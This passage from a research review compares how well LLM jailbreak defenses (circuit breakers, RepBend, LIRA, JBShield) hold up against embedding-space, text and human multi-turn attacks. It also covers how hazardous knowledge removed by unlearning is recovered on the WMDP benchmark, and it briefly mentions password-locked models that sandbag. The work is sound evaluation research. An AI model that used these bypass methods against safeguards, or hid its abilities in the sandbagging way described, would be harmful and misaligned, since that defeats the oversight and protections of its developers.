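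| Defense | GCG, HarmBench judge | REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench judge | Embedding attack, HarmBench judge | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 52.5 | 100 | 90.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 2.9 | 13.8 | 90.2 | 29.3 |
| RepBend | 2.9 | 11.3 | 73.2 | 39.0 |
| Triplet loss | 0 | 0 | 65.9 | 12.2 |
| Triplet loss with harder examples | 0 | 3.8 | 75.6 | 4.9 |

By HarmBench's judge, the pattern held. Every defense stopped nearly all GCG attacks, and every one failed against most embedding-space attacks.

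StrongREJECT counted only 29 percent of the attacks on circuit breakers as successes, compared with 90 percent for HarmBench's judge. Simko and colleagues think HarmBench's judge often decides by the opening of a reply, even if the rest is nonsense. Circuit breakers tend to produce replies that turn into nonsense after the opening, so some of the successes that Schwinn and Geisler counted may have been useless to an attacker. Zou and colleagues had checked their judge's verdicts by hand and may have rejected such replies. If so, the original and new success rates are not fully comparable.

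In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) reached 95 percent on unseen requests to the same circuit-breaker model with one universal set of appended vectors, also using StrongREJECT. The 29 percent is therefore not an upper limit, and an attacker who optimizes well can evidently still get useful answers from the model.

A researcher who tried only one of the six settings could have ranked either circuit breakers or RepBend first. By StrongREJECT, the attack in one setting succeeded on 12 percent of requests with circuit breakers and 2 percent with RepBend, while in another it succeeded on 2 percent with circuit breakers and 20 percent with RepBend. The two triplet models differ by three requests out of 41, and Simko and colleagues warn that more settings or attempts might break them too. Attacks also succeeded much more often on Mistral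 7B, both against circuit breakers and against the team's own defense.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* describes LIRA, a defense that trains a model to represent a request with a jailbreak like the same request without one, which the model already refuses. The adversarial version, AdLIRA, trains the early layers to find new representations that elicit harmful answers and the middle layers to neutralize them. The text attack in this comparison was PEZ, with ten attempts per request.

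| Model and defense | Embedding attack (percent) | PEZ (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, refusal training only | 95.3 | 57.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, circuit breakers | 93.7 | 22.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AdLIRA | 49.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal training only | 93.8 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, circuit breakers | 65.6 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdLIRA | 28.1 | – |

On Gemma, circuit breakers more than halved the success of PEZ but made almost no difference to the embedding-space attack. AdLIRA did much better against both attacks. The 49 and 28 percent figures come from a restricted version of the embedding-space attack, which ignored all gradient entries below a small threshold. The unrestricted version nearly always succeeded.

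Representation rerouting seems to work against simpler changes to activations. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested it on models that hide an ability unless the user gives a password. A fixed edit to the activations recovered 99 percent of the hidden performance in the ordinary locked model. After rerouting, the same edit recovered nothing, and the fine-tuning in this experiment recovered at most 19 percent. The ability was still there, because the model was almost as accurate as the original when given the password. Removing the small set of weights added by the rerouting restored the ordinary lock. The paper claims resistance only to the fixed interventions it tested, and acknowledges that attacks optimized for each input break circuit breakers.

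### Resistance to text attacks

Circuit breakers evidently help a good deal against text attacks. In tests by Simko and colleagues, they cut the success rate of REINFORCE-GCG from 52.5 to 13.8 percent, or from 40 to 3.8 percent when scored with StrongREJECT. A 100 percent success rate for embedding attacks with and without the defense doesn't measure this benefit.

*AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) tested circuit breakers on Llama 2 7B using a model that generates adversarial suffixes in bulk. With 200 suffixes per request, the attack succeeded on none of the 100 requests in one test set and 10 of the 520 in AdvBench. The suffix generator was trained on attacks against the undefended model, so the test did not cover an attacker who adapts to the defense.

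JBShield, another defense, looks for signs of a jailbreak in the model's activations and was reported to hold GCG to a 0 percent success rate. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) adapted the attack by including the detector in its objective, which raised the success rate of this text-only attack to as much as 53.4 percent. The paper also presents a stronger detector that held an adaptive text attack to 7 percent, but it lists embedding-space optimization as an open problem.

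Attackers can also exploit servers that let users impose a fixed structure on the output. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) did this against the released circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B. The defense helped against a jailbreak prompt or a malicious output format alone, but the two combined bypassed it.

Human testers did better than any of the automated text attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to attack defended versions of Llama 3 8B through an ordinary chat window. Up to three testers attempted each of 240 HarmBench requests, with 30 minutes per tester. Human reviewers and GPT-4o had to confirm every success. On three open defenses, including circuit breakers, the testers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. A successful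 attack on the circuit-breaker model took 14 minutes on average.

About 92 percent of the successful attacks needed more than one turn of conversation. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, so this result does not contradict their measurements. It does show that an attacker can elicit the harmful answers that remain in the model using only text, without access to its vectors or weights. The embedding-space attack had shown that such answers remained, but not which texts would elicit them or how long that would take.

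The human testers also did well against Cygnet, a closed model from the company Gray Swan that combines circuit breakers with other methods, succeeding on 70.4 percent of requests. Zou and colleagues had reported a 0 percent success rate for every text attack on it. Li and colleagues note that Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than the plain circuit-breaker model but was less resistant to human testers. The 7.9 percent success rate reported for an embedding-space attack on Cygnet comes from the original version of the attack. Outside researchers can't run the stronger version on Cygnet because they don't have its weights.

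## Recovering facts from models trained to forget them

Circuit breakers leave harmful knowledge in a model and disrupt the text that would express it. Unlearning is meant to delete the knowledge, so that even a successful attack cannot recover it. Embedding-space attacks can test whether the knowledge is gone. However, answer forcing can make a model appear to contain facts that it has lost or never had, and researchers disagree about how much of the published evidence this undermines.

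### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning is *exact* if nobody can distinguish the result from a model that never had the data. Write f_u for the unlearned model and f_ret for a model trained from scratch on everything except the material to be forgotten. Exact unlearning requires that, for every input x and output y in the training data,

p(f_u(x) = y) = p(f_ret(x) = y)

Retraining from scratch meets this standard by definition. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu et al., 2025) describes an option that takes less computation, in which the data is divided among several models and only those trained on the deleted records are retrained. Retraining a modern language model takes too much computation, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). Researchers therefore rarely have f_ret to compare with and rely on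 benchmark scores.

*Approximate* unlearning changes the existing model to try to bring it close to f_ret, but most methods don't guarantee how close it gets. One simple method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted text less probable. Gradient difference combines this with ordinary training on text that the model should keep.

A model that gives wrong answers after unlearning may have lost the facts, or it may still contain them but be less likely to state them. Łucki, Wei and colleagues call the second case obfuscation in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). By their standard, unlearning has failed if someone can restore much of the lost accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on text almost unrelated to the forgotten subject. This standard works only if the recovery method doesn't supply the answers itself.

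### Fifty-five questions about Harry Potter

In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich published a version of Llama 2 7B that they had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. Schwinn and colleagues attacked it with the same signed gradient steps they used for jailbreaks. They had GPT-4 write 55 questions with short answers, plus a target string for each that introduces an answer without containing it. When they asked who Harry's godfather was, the unlearned model produced text about a different book. Under attack, it replied, "Yes, Harry's godfather is none other than Sirius Black".

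The original Llama 2 answered 19 of 55 questions correctly (34.5 percent), and the unlearned model answered 2 (3.6 percent). The table shows the percentage of questions the unlearned model answered under attack. A question counted as answered if any reply during the attack contained the right keyword.

| Attack | 1 appended vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 25.5 | 21.8 | 20.0 |
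| Universal | 30.9 | 30.9 | 25.5 |

Two earlier methods, which search the model's intermediate layers for deleted facts without optimizing anything, scored 7.2 and 9.0 percent.

The best result, 17 questions, is close to the original model's 19. But the original model answered each question once, while the attack had a new chance after each of its 100 steps. Schwinn and colleagues do not report how the original model would do with 100 attempts.

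With 100 random samples per question and no attack, the unlearned model answered 27.8 percent of the questions, after some tuning of how random the samples were. Repeated sampling recovered nearly as much as the best embedding-space result and slightly more than any individual attack. This strengthens the evidence that the model still contained the facts, because resampling can't add information to a model. It also means that the attack contributed less than the rise from 3.6 to 30.9 percent suggests. Combining the attack with repeated sampling reached 38.2 percent.

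Some of the answers may have been correct by chance, since a hundred varied replies to a question about a character's name will contain many names. Anyone who doesn't already know the answer would also have to pick it out from the wrong ones. In one reply, the model gave several emojis as the name of a three-headed dog before giving the correct answer, "Fluffy".

### Answers from intermediate layers

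Schwinn and colleagues also looked for answers in the model's intermediate layers, using a technique that interpretability researchers call the *logit lens*. The vector at each position has the same length in every layer, so they could multiply it by the output matrix after any layer and get a score for every token.

At each step of the reply, the researchers took the most probable token from every layer but added only the last layer's token to the input for the next step. The tokens from layer 20, for example, formed an alternative reply that the user would normally never see. If unlearning had changed only the last few layers to replace "Hogsmeade" with something else, the correct name might still appear in an earlier layer.

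The last layer gave more correct answers than any other, and the first 16 of the 32 layers gave none. Counting answers from all the layers raised the scores, but it also gave the attack up to 32 times as many chances.

### Why fewer vectors worked better

Schwinn and colleagues attribute the better results with fewer vectors to less overfitting, which had also hurt some of their jailbreaks. Consistent with this, when the perturbations were large, the attack succeeded less often and the replies had higher perplexity.

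In the table above, the results for 1 and 20 vectors differ by only three questions in each row, which could be chance. A test on unseen questions gives better evidence. The researchers optimized one universal perturbation on about a quarter of the questions and tested it on the other 42. Counting all layers, a single vector recovered 12 answers and 20 vectors recovered 7. Counting only the last layer, they recovered 10 and 3.

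For jailbreaks of Llama 2, by contrast, more vectors had helped the individual attack. Damage to the model's other abilities probably matters more when recovering facts, because a factual question has one right answer, while a jailbreak can succeed with any reply that complies. Tarasov and colleagues found that an optimized vector can cut a model's score on a knowledge test almost to zero, although their vectors had to force much longer texts.

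The model answered 12 of the 42 test questions correctly (28.6 percent), close to the 30.9 percent on the questions used for optimization. The optimization did not use the test questions, so it could not have adapted the vector to any of them.

### Invented authors and a real book

The TOFU benchmark ("task of fictitious unlearning") contains questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model can learn these facts only from the benchmark, so researchers can tell exactly which facts it should be able to produce before and after unlearning. Schwinn and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the whole set, then made it unlearn 1 percent of the data, or about two authors. The attack used the target string "Sure, the answer is" for every question.

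The metric was ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a reply shares with the correct answer, and only the best of several replies counted. (The paper says the minimum score, which is probably a slip.) Without an attack, models trained to forget by gradient ascent scored 0.28, and those trained by gradient difference scored 0.26. Under attack, the models scored 0.49 to 0.54, with little difference between using 1, 5 and 20 vectors. With universal vectors optimized on a quarter of the questions, they scored up to 0.52 on the rest.

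Word overlap is a poor measure of factual knowledge. Suppose the correct answer is "Mara Lindqvist was born in Oslo in 1961" and the model replies, "Mara Lindqvist was born in Lima in 1974". Six of the eight words match, for a score of 0.75, but the place and year are wrong. Gradient ascent can also damage a model's ability to write normal sentences, and an attack that restored only that ability would raise the score without recovering any facts. Running the same attack on a Llama 2 model never trained on TOFU would show how much of the increase comes from sentence structure, but Schwinn and colleagues do not report this test.

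A last experiment tested whether text could be extracted from the training data of Llama 3 8B, which had not undergone unlearning. One universal perturbation was optimized on 527 pairs of consecutive sentences from the first Harry Potter book to make the second sentence of each pair more probable after the first. On 100 other pairs, the overlap between the model's continuation and the real one rose from 0.11 to 0.22.

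This may be partly memorized text. But 527 pairs are also enough for the vectors to encode the book's style and the names of its main characters, which would increase the overlap on any page. A test on a novel published after the model's training could separate the two explanations. *CoSPED* (2025) similarly optimizes soft prompts on known passages to recover the continuations of other passages the model has memorized.

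### Hazardous knowledge

Developers have stronger reasons to remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology and 1,987 about cybersecurity. Experts wrote the questions about facts that are related to dangerous work but harmless in themselves. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example a question about which animal researchers used in a study of kidney failure.

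Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25 percent. The tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and counts the most probable letter as its answer. Because the model doesn't have to write anything, even one that would refuse to answer gets a score.

Łucki and colleagues tested three versions of Zephyr-7B, a 2023 chat model. The first was trained with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which teaches a model to produce noisy activations when it processes hazardous text. The second was trained with NPO (negative preference optimization), which makes hazardous answers less probable. The third, included for comparison, had only refusal training on the same subjects. The original model scored 64.4 percent on the biology questions. The table gives the three versions' scores in percent.

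| Recovery method | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Universal text prefix | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Pruning of selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on five examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Removal of directions from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

Łucki and colleagues generated the text prefix with a version of GCG that they adapted to unlearning. Earlier researchers had reported that ordinary GCG did not work against RMU. The last method resembles removing the refusal direction, but it computes a separate direction for every layer from the difference between the original and the unlearned model.

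RMU had the least effect on general knowledge. The RMU model scored 57.1 percent on MMLU, compared with 58.1 percent for the original. RMU was also the easiest to undo, and removing the directions restored the original accuracy. NPO was harder to undo but lowered the MMLU score to 52.1 percent. Łucki and colleagues conclude that current unlearning methods mostly hide hazardous knowledge, much as refusal training does.

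The NPO model's scores in the table may not reflect knowledge of biology. Its highest score is 47.4 percent, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option gets 46 percent of these questions right. But this strategy alone can't explain why the NPO model reached 52.7 percent after fine-tuning on ten examples from the material it was meant to keep, or why two of the methods in the table brought the RMU model above 60 percent.

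None of the attacks in the table optimized input embeddings. Removing directions is an attack on activations, but it provides some of the best evidence that RMU leaves knowledge behind. The projection only takes information out of the activations, and the researchers found the directions with a separate set of questions, so it is hard to see how the attack could supply hundreds of correct answers.

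*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports similar results for two other unlearning methods that redirect activations. Removing directions, pruning and fine-tuning often restored nearly the original accuracy. Attacks designed for biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity, which a perturbation fitted to biology questions is unlikely to contain.

### Choosing the right letter and giving the right answer

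A model can score well on multiple-choice questions and still not give an attacker useful answers. Łucki and colleagues found that some text prefixes made the RMU model converse normally about hazardous topics again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes that produced the highest scores did not always restore conversation.

Feng and colleagues found that, with the text prefix, the RMU model scored 53.9 percent when they compared the probabilities of the four letters. When it had to write out the answers to the same questions, it scored 26.3 percent, little better than without the prefix. The prefix may have helped the model use clues in the options, or the model may have had access to the right answer while the noise from RMU still spoiled longer replies. The two scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

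The test format can also change which unlearning method looks best. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared 12 methods on Llama 3 8B and checked whether the models' written answers still implied the forgotten facts. RMU left a moderate amount of this information. Methods that push the output away from the original model's left almost none, but damaged the model's writing more than the multiple-choice scores indicated.

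### The objection that soft prompts can force any answer

Chen and colleagues argue that soft-prompt attacks are too powerful to show whether unlearning worked. They tested Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B without any training on TOFU, after training on it, and after training followed by one of seven unlearning methods. The first group is the control and should know nothing about TOFU's invented authors, although this is slightly less certain for Llama 3, which came out after TOFU.

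For each question, the researchers appended a soft prompt and optimized it until the model produced the correct answer. They began with a one-vector prompt and doubled its length after each failure, up to 16 vectors. If unlearning had removed the facts, the unlearned models should have needed more vectors than the models that still knew them. The table gives the average number of vectors needed.

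| Model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned (range over seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. When Chen and colleagues allowed more optimization steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer in every model.

They also optimized soft prompts to produce random strings of letters, digits and punctuation, which no model could have learned. One vector could make the model output 150 characters, and ten could make it output more than 400. Some runs failed and had to be restarted from a different random point, but no string took more than ten restarts.

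These strings are well within the capacity found in other experiments. Each character is one of 94 possibilities, so it carries log₂ 94, or about 6.6 bits. A 150-character string therefore carries 983 bits, far fewer than the 4,540 bits of random words that Kuratov and colleagues obtained from one vector. The result also fits Fort's dimension argument.

Chen and colleagues conclude that soft-prompt attacks misrepresent how well unlearning works. But their failure to find a difference does not prove there is none, and their measure, the number of vectors, was coarse. It could only be 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, and its standard deviations were about as large as its averages.

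The answers were also much shorter than the text one vector can force. A model's prior knowledge might matter more for longer texts, as it did in the experiments by Kuratov and colleagues, where the longest book passage one vector could encode had about twice as many tokens as the longest string of random words. Auditors might therefore be able to tell whether a model knows a text by measuring how much of it one vector can force, but nobody seems to have tried this on unlearned models.

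Feng and colleagues recommend a related test with real tokens. The *adversarial compression ratio* divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it:

ACR = |y| / |x*|

If a 5-token prompt produces a 30-token answer, the ratio of answer length to prompt length is 6. Such a short prompt can hold little of the answer, so most of it must come from the model. This reasoning fails for continuous vectors, because a single vector can encode dozens of tokens. Feng and colleagues regard a high ratio as strong evidence that a model still contains a text, but a low ratio as inconclusive. In their experiments on WMDP, the ranking of unlearned models depended on whether the models had to choose a letter or write out the answer.

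### What the optimizer was told

Chen and colleagues present their audit as an instance of the attack by Schwinn and colleagues, but the two experiments minimize different losses. Write q for the embeddings of the question and u for the appended vectors. Chen and colleagues minimize

−log p(answer | q ‖ u)

and Schwinn and colleagues minimize

−log p(opening | q ‖ u)

and then let the model continue. In the first case, every gradient step pulls the model toward the correct answer, so its appearance reveals nothing about what the model knew. In the second case, the loss contains "Yes, Harry's godfather is none other than" or something similar. One vector has more than enough room for "Sirius Black", but the optimizer has no reason to put that name there instead of any other. If the model then writes the right name, the most likely source is its own weights.

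The objection therefore invalidates any audit that optimizes toward a known answer, but it does not explain the Harry Potter results. In discussing text attacks such as GCG, Chen and colleagues say it's unclear whether attacks that force only the opening of a reply could bring out specific unlearned passages. The Harry Potter results suggest that forcing the opening is sometimes enough, at least for short facts.

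Even when the answer is hidden from the attack, recovering it doesn't prove that the model retained the fact. The attack may succeed by repeated guessing, since the Harry Potter test allows many attempts. In the TOFU test, which scores word overlap, the attack may raise the score by improving the form of the reply. Reviewers also have to check the target strings for hints. Schwinn and colleagues checked theirs by hand.

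### Universal perturbations and held-out questions

Che and colleagues used only universal attacks when they compared eight unlearning methods, to guard against answer forcing. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same principle to models that process images. One of its attacks is a single change to the pixels, learned on one set of examples and tested on a separate set.

Feng and colleagues doubt that even this is enough. They calculate that a 100-token text prefix, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, can carry about 1,500 bits. Łucki and colleagues used a prefix of this length on about 1,300 biology questions. Each answer is one of four letters, or 2 bits, so specifying the correct answers to 55 percent of the questions would take about 1,430 bits. In principle, the prefix itself could contain nearly all the answers it seemed to recover.

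But the prefix could only contain information that the optimizer had received. Łucki and colleagues optimized it on six multiple-choice questions, whose answer letters carry 12 bits in total. The method also gets information by comparing the unlearned model's activations with the original model's, but only on the material used in the optimization. The prefix therefore can't have contained the answers to the more than 1,200 questions that the optimizer never processed.

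A second experiment by Feng and colleagues raises a more serious problem. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorized them, then optimized a prefix on this model using seven of the questions. When they gave the prefix to the original model, which had not undergone this training or any unlearning, its accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent.

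A universal prefix raised the score by 14 points in a model that had not undergone unlearning. Feng and colleagues interpret this as the prefix injecting knowledge, but seven questions seem too few for that, and the prefix may have just made the model better at multiple-choice tests. Without testing such a model as a control, researchers could mistake a similar rise in an unlearned model for the recovery of deleted facts.

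Held-out questions can also share patterns with the questions used in the optimization. Feng and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on some of them. Its accuracy also improved on questions about other invented authors, even though facts about one author should not help with questions about another. They attribute this to regularities in the benchmark. Their experiment used fine-tuning, but a universal perturbation could learn such regularities too.

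### Models that never saw the facts

The most direct control is to run the same attack on a model that never learned the facts. For real hazardous knowledge, this means training a model from scratch on filtered data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with several models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, or 8 to 9 percent of the documents. Some relevant facts may have got past the filter, so these models only approximate one that never learned them.

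The researchers then attacked the models' activations at several layers with one universal perturbation, optimized to produce correct answers to 32 held-out questions. They used two versions of the WMDP biology test. The first kept the multiple-choice format but excluded questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. The second, a *cloze* test, had 1,076 questions. Without showing the model the options, the researchers calculated the probability it assigned to each answer text separately, adjusted for length.

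The attack was "surprisingly effective" on the multiple-choice test, even against the filtered models, but not on the cloze test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the perturbation gave the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. If so, a universal attack can make a model appear to contain facts it never learned, even when the test uses held-out questions. The researchers had tried to exclude such tricks by removing guessable questions, but this apparently did not exclude all of them.

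The result also suggests that answer forcing is not inevitable. The attacker controlled vectors at several layers, far more than it takes to force 150 random characters, but the cloze scores stayed low because a single perturbation had to work on questions it had not been fitted to.

The table compares the controls in the main experiments.

| Experiment | Test answers hidden from the optimizer | One perturbation for many questions | Separate test questions | Model that never saw the facts |
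|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and colleagues, individual attacks on Harry Potter and TOFU | Yes | No | No | No |
| Schwinn and colleagues, universal attacks with a test split | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Łucki and colleagues, universal text prefix | All but six | Yes | All but six | No |
| Chen and colleagues, TOFU | No | No | No | Yes |
| O'Brien and colleagues, universal activation attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

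Only O'Brien and colleagues used all four controls, and they tested the model's scores for supplied answers rather than answers it wrote. TOFU would make an equivalent test of written answers fairly easy. Researchers could optimize one soft prompt toward "Sure, the answer is" on some of the questions, then count the correct facts in replies to the others. If an unlearned model stated more of them than an untouched Llama 2 under the same attack, the extra facts would almost certainly have come from the unlearned model's weights. Schwinn and colleagues and Chen and colleagues had the models for this experiment, but neither group reports running it.

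## Predicting which models will fail against text attacks

For many language models, only the developer has the weights, so people who misuse them can only type text. Embedding-space attacks may still help protect these models, because the developer can run them before release. If models that fail badly under embedding-space attacks also fail badly under text attacks, the developer can use the former as a stand-in for text attacks that take too long to run or haven't been invented yet.

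### The stress-test argument

Testing with text gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. If five text attacks fail, a sixth may still work, and nobody can check every possible text. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 10¹⁰² texts of 20 tokens. As Che and colleagues point out, that is far more than the number of particles in the known universe.

Evaluators can't foresee every attack, so Che and colleagues propose testing language models with tampering attacks, which go beyond anything a user of a chat window could do. Engineers similarly design buildings for loads several times as large as the ones they expect, because they can't foresee every storm or crowd. Che and colleagues want to measure tampering directly in open-weight models, where it is a realistic threat, and to use it in closed models because it might indicate weaknesses that future text attacks will exploit.

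For input vectors, the argument has a mathematical basis. Write T for the set of all texts of a given length, V for the set of all vector sequences of that length, and s(x) for how harmful the model's reply to x is. Every text is also a sequence of vectors, so V contains T, and therefore

max over V of s(x) ≥ max over T of s(x)

Every text is also a sequence of embedding vectors, so the best possible embedding-space attack is at least as strong as the best possible text attack of the same length. But the optimizer may not find the best possible attack. The original test of circuit breakers, for example, greatly underestimated what an embedding-space attack could do. Many attacks also limit which vectors may change and by how much. The allowed vectors then exclude some texts, so the best text attack may be stronger.

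A model's resistance to embedding-space attacks may not predict its resistance to text attacks, because the two differ in kind as well as strength. A model could withstand altered vectors but fail against clever wording, or the reverse. Only experiments can show whether models vulnerable to one kind of attack tend to be vulnerable to the other.

### Ranking models and bounding the worst case

A stand-in for the best text attack can be used to rank models by vulnerability or to put an upper bound on how often the text attack will succeed. Suppose the best text attack succeeds on 10, 30 and 50 percent of requests to three models. A weak stand-in that succeeds on 1, 3 and 5 percent ranks the models perfectly, but taking its scores literally would greatly underestimate the danger. A stand-in that succeeds on 100 percent of requests to every model gives an upper bound for each, but it can't be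 used to tell which is the most vulnerable.

A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs a stand-in test whose results correlate with the models' failures against text attacks. Arguing that a model is safe enough to release requires a test that puts an upper bound on those failures, and a test can have either property without the other.

With enough data, a tester can also use a correlation to estimate the danger. In the example, the tester could multiply the weak stand-in's scores by ten. But this works only if the same factor applies to the next attack and to the next model, which the developer may have trained differently.

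### Eleven attacks on 65 unlearned models

Che and colleagues carried out the most detailed test of this idea. They used eight unlearning methods to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model to forget hazardous biology, saving eight versions at even intervals during each run. Adding one model published by another group gave them 65 models. They measured how much each of 11 attacks raised a model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

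Five of the attacks used text: GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST, a version of PAIR that writes one suffix for all questions, and a handwritten prompt that presents the questions as an answer key checked by experts. The other six were tampering attacks. One changed embeddings and one changed activations. A third, pruning, deleted the 15 percent of weights that mattered least to the model's computations. Benign fine-tuning trained the model a little further on text unrelated to biology. The last two, which the paper calls adversarial fine-tuning, trained it on biology papers. One updated all the weights, and the other used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

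The embedding attack had much less freedom than the soft-prompt attacks on chat models. It changed only the vectors of the standard sentence introducing the test as multiple-choice questions about biology, and it limited the size of the change. The activation attack did the same at layer 5. Both attacks optimized a single perturbation on 64 held-out questions and used it for all questions. Each took 600 forward and 600 backward passes, while GCG took 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes and up to 50 backward passes.

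The five text attacks stand in for attacks that haven't been invented yet. This is reasonable because none of the unlearning methods had trained the models to resist these five. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, for the best version of each method. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
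| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |

RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful text toward random noise, and ELM trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject. TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and PB&J removes certain directions from the model's activations. Representation rerouting is the training method used in circuit breakers.

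The *unlearning score* in the last column rewards a method for removing hazardous knowledge and penalizes it for damaging everything else:

score = (drop in WMDP accuracy − drop in general ability) / (original WMDP accuracy − 25 percent)

General ability is a weighted average of two multiple-choice tests and a conversation test, which counts for half. With representation rerouting, WMDP accuracy fell by 44 points and general ability by 1 point. The largest useful fall in WMDP accuracy was 45 points, so the score is (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96. TAR was the only method that resisted tampering, but both TAR and gradient difference left the model barely able to write fluent sentences.

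In the first row of the table, which serves as a control, the best text attack raised the original model's accuracy by 5 points, although no knowledge had been removed from that model. Some text attacks therefore made the model better at multiple-choice tests in general. Among the unlearned models in the table, only RMU, its variant and ELM gained more than 5 points from text attacks. For the other five methods, text attacks may have recovered almost no biology knowledge.

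The large gains came mainly from fine-tuning. One training step on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers raised the accuracy of the models from six of the eight methods by more than 25 points. A single step can hardly teach a model hundreds of facts, so most of this knowledge must have remained after unlearning. (The paper says that all its fine-tuning took 16 steps or fewer, but its appendix lists several runs of 25 or 50 steps.)

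### Correlation without a bound, and a bound without correlation

Che and colleagues tested whether tampering attacks could predict the success of text attacks. For each model, they compared the gain from each tampering attack with the gain from the best of the five text attacks, giving more weight to models with higher unlearning scores. Four tampering attacks had clear positive correlations with the text results: the embedding attack, the activation attack, pruning and benign fine-tuning.

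The values in the next table come from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, rather than the paper itself. A correlation of 1 means the models lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The third column shows how often the tampering attack beat a text attack, and the last shows its average gain as a multiple of the text attacks' gain.

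| Tampering attack | Correlation with best text attack | Text attacks beaten (percent) | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.58 | 54 | 0.99 |
| Activation | 0.66 | 72 | 2.94 |
| Pruning | 0.87 | 20 | 0.17 |
| Benign fine-tuning | 0.84 | 51 | 1.72 |
| Stronger of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks | −0.16 | 98 | 8.12 |

If these values are right, pruning predicted text-attack success better than the embedding attack did, and the embedding attack was not a safe upper bound on that success. The squared correlations imply that a linear fit explains about a third of the variation for the embedding attack and three quarters for pruning. The embedding attack was also about as strong as an ordinary text attack, beating it only about half the time. It was probably weak largely because its perturbation was limited, since an unrestricted soft prompt can make a model output almost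 anything.

Pruning best predicted how the models would rank under text attacks, but it recovered only about a sixth as much lost accuracy as text attacks did. According to Che and colleagues, the stronger of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models, so it gave a nearly reliable upper bound on what text attacks could recover. But the amount it recovered had almost no correlation with the text results. This makes sense, because fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy in nearly all the models, including those that resisted text attacks well.

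The upper bound was also very loose. With representation rerouting, tampering raised accuracy to 66 percent, while text attacks raised it to 28 percent. Fine-tuning could greatly exaggerate the danger to a closed model, or the five text attacks could have been poor and better ones will reach similar accuracy.

Experiments by Łucki and colleagues support the second reading for at least one method. Ordinary GCG had failed against RMU, but their adapted version recovered about three quarters as much accuracy as fine-tuning did. They used Zephyr-7B, so the comparison with Llama 3 is loose. Still, a developer could have predicted the adapted attack's result much more accurately from fine-tuning than from the early text attacks.

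The correlations are less certain than a sample of 64 models would suggest, because the eight versions saved during each training run resemble each other. The sample is closer to eight independent cases, and Che and colleagues therefore warn that their p-values are only a rough guide. The degree of unlearning can also create a correlation by itself. Versions saved early in training have forgotten little that an attack could recover, so all attacks have low gains on the same models. Weighting by unlearning score reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

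### Three components

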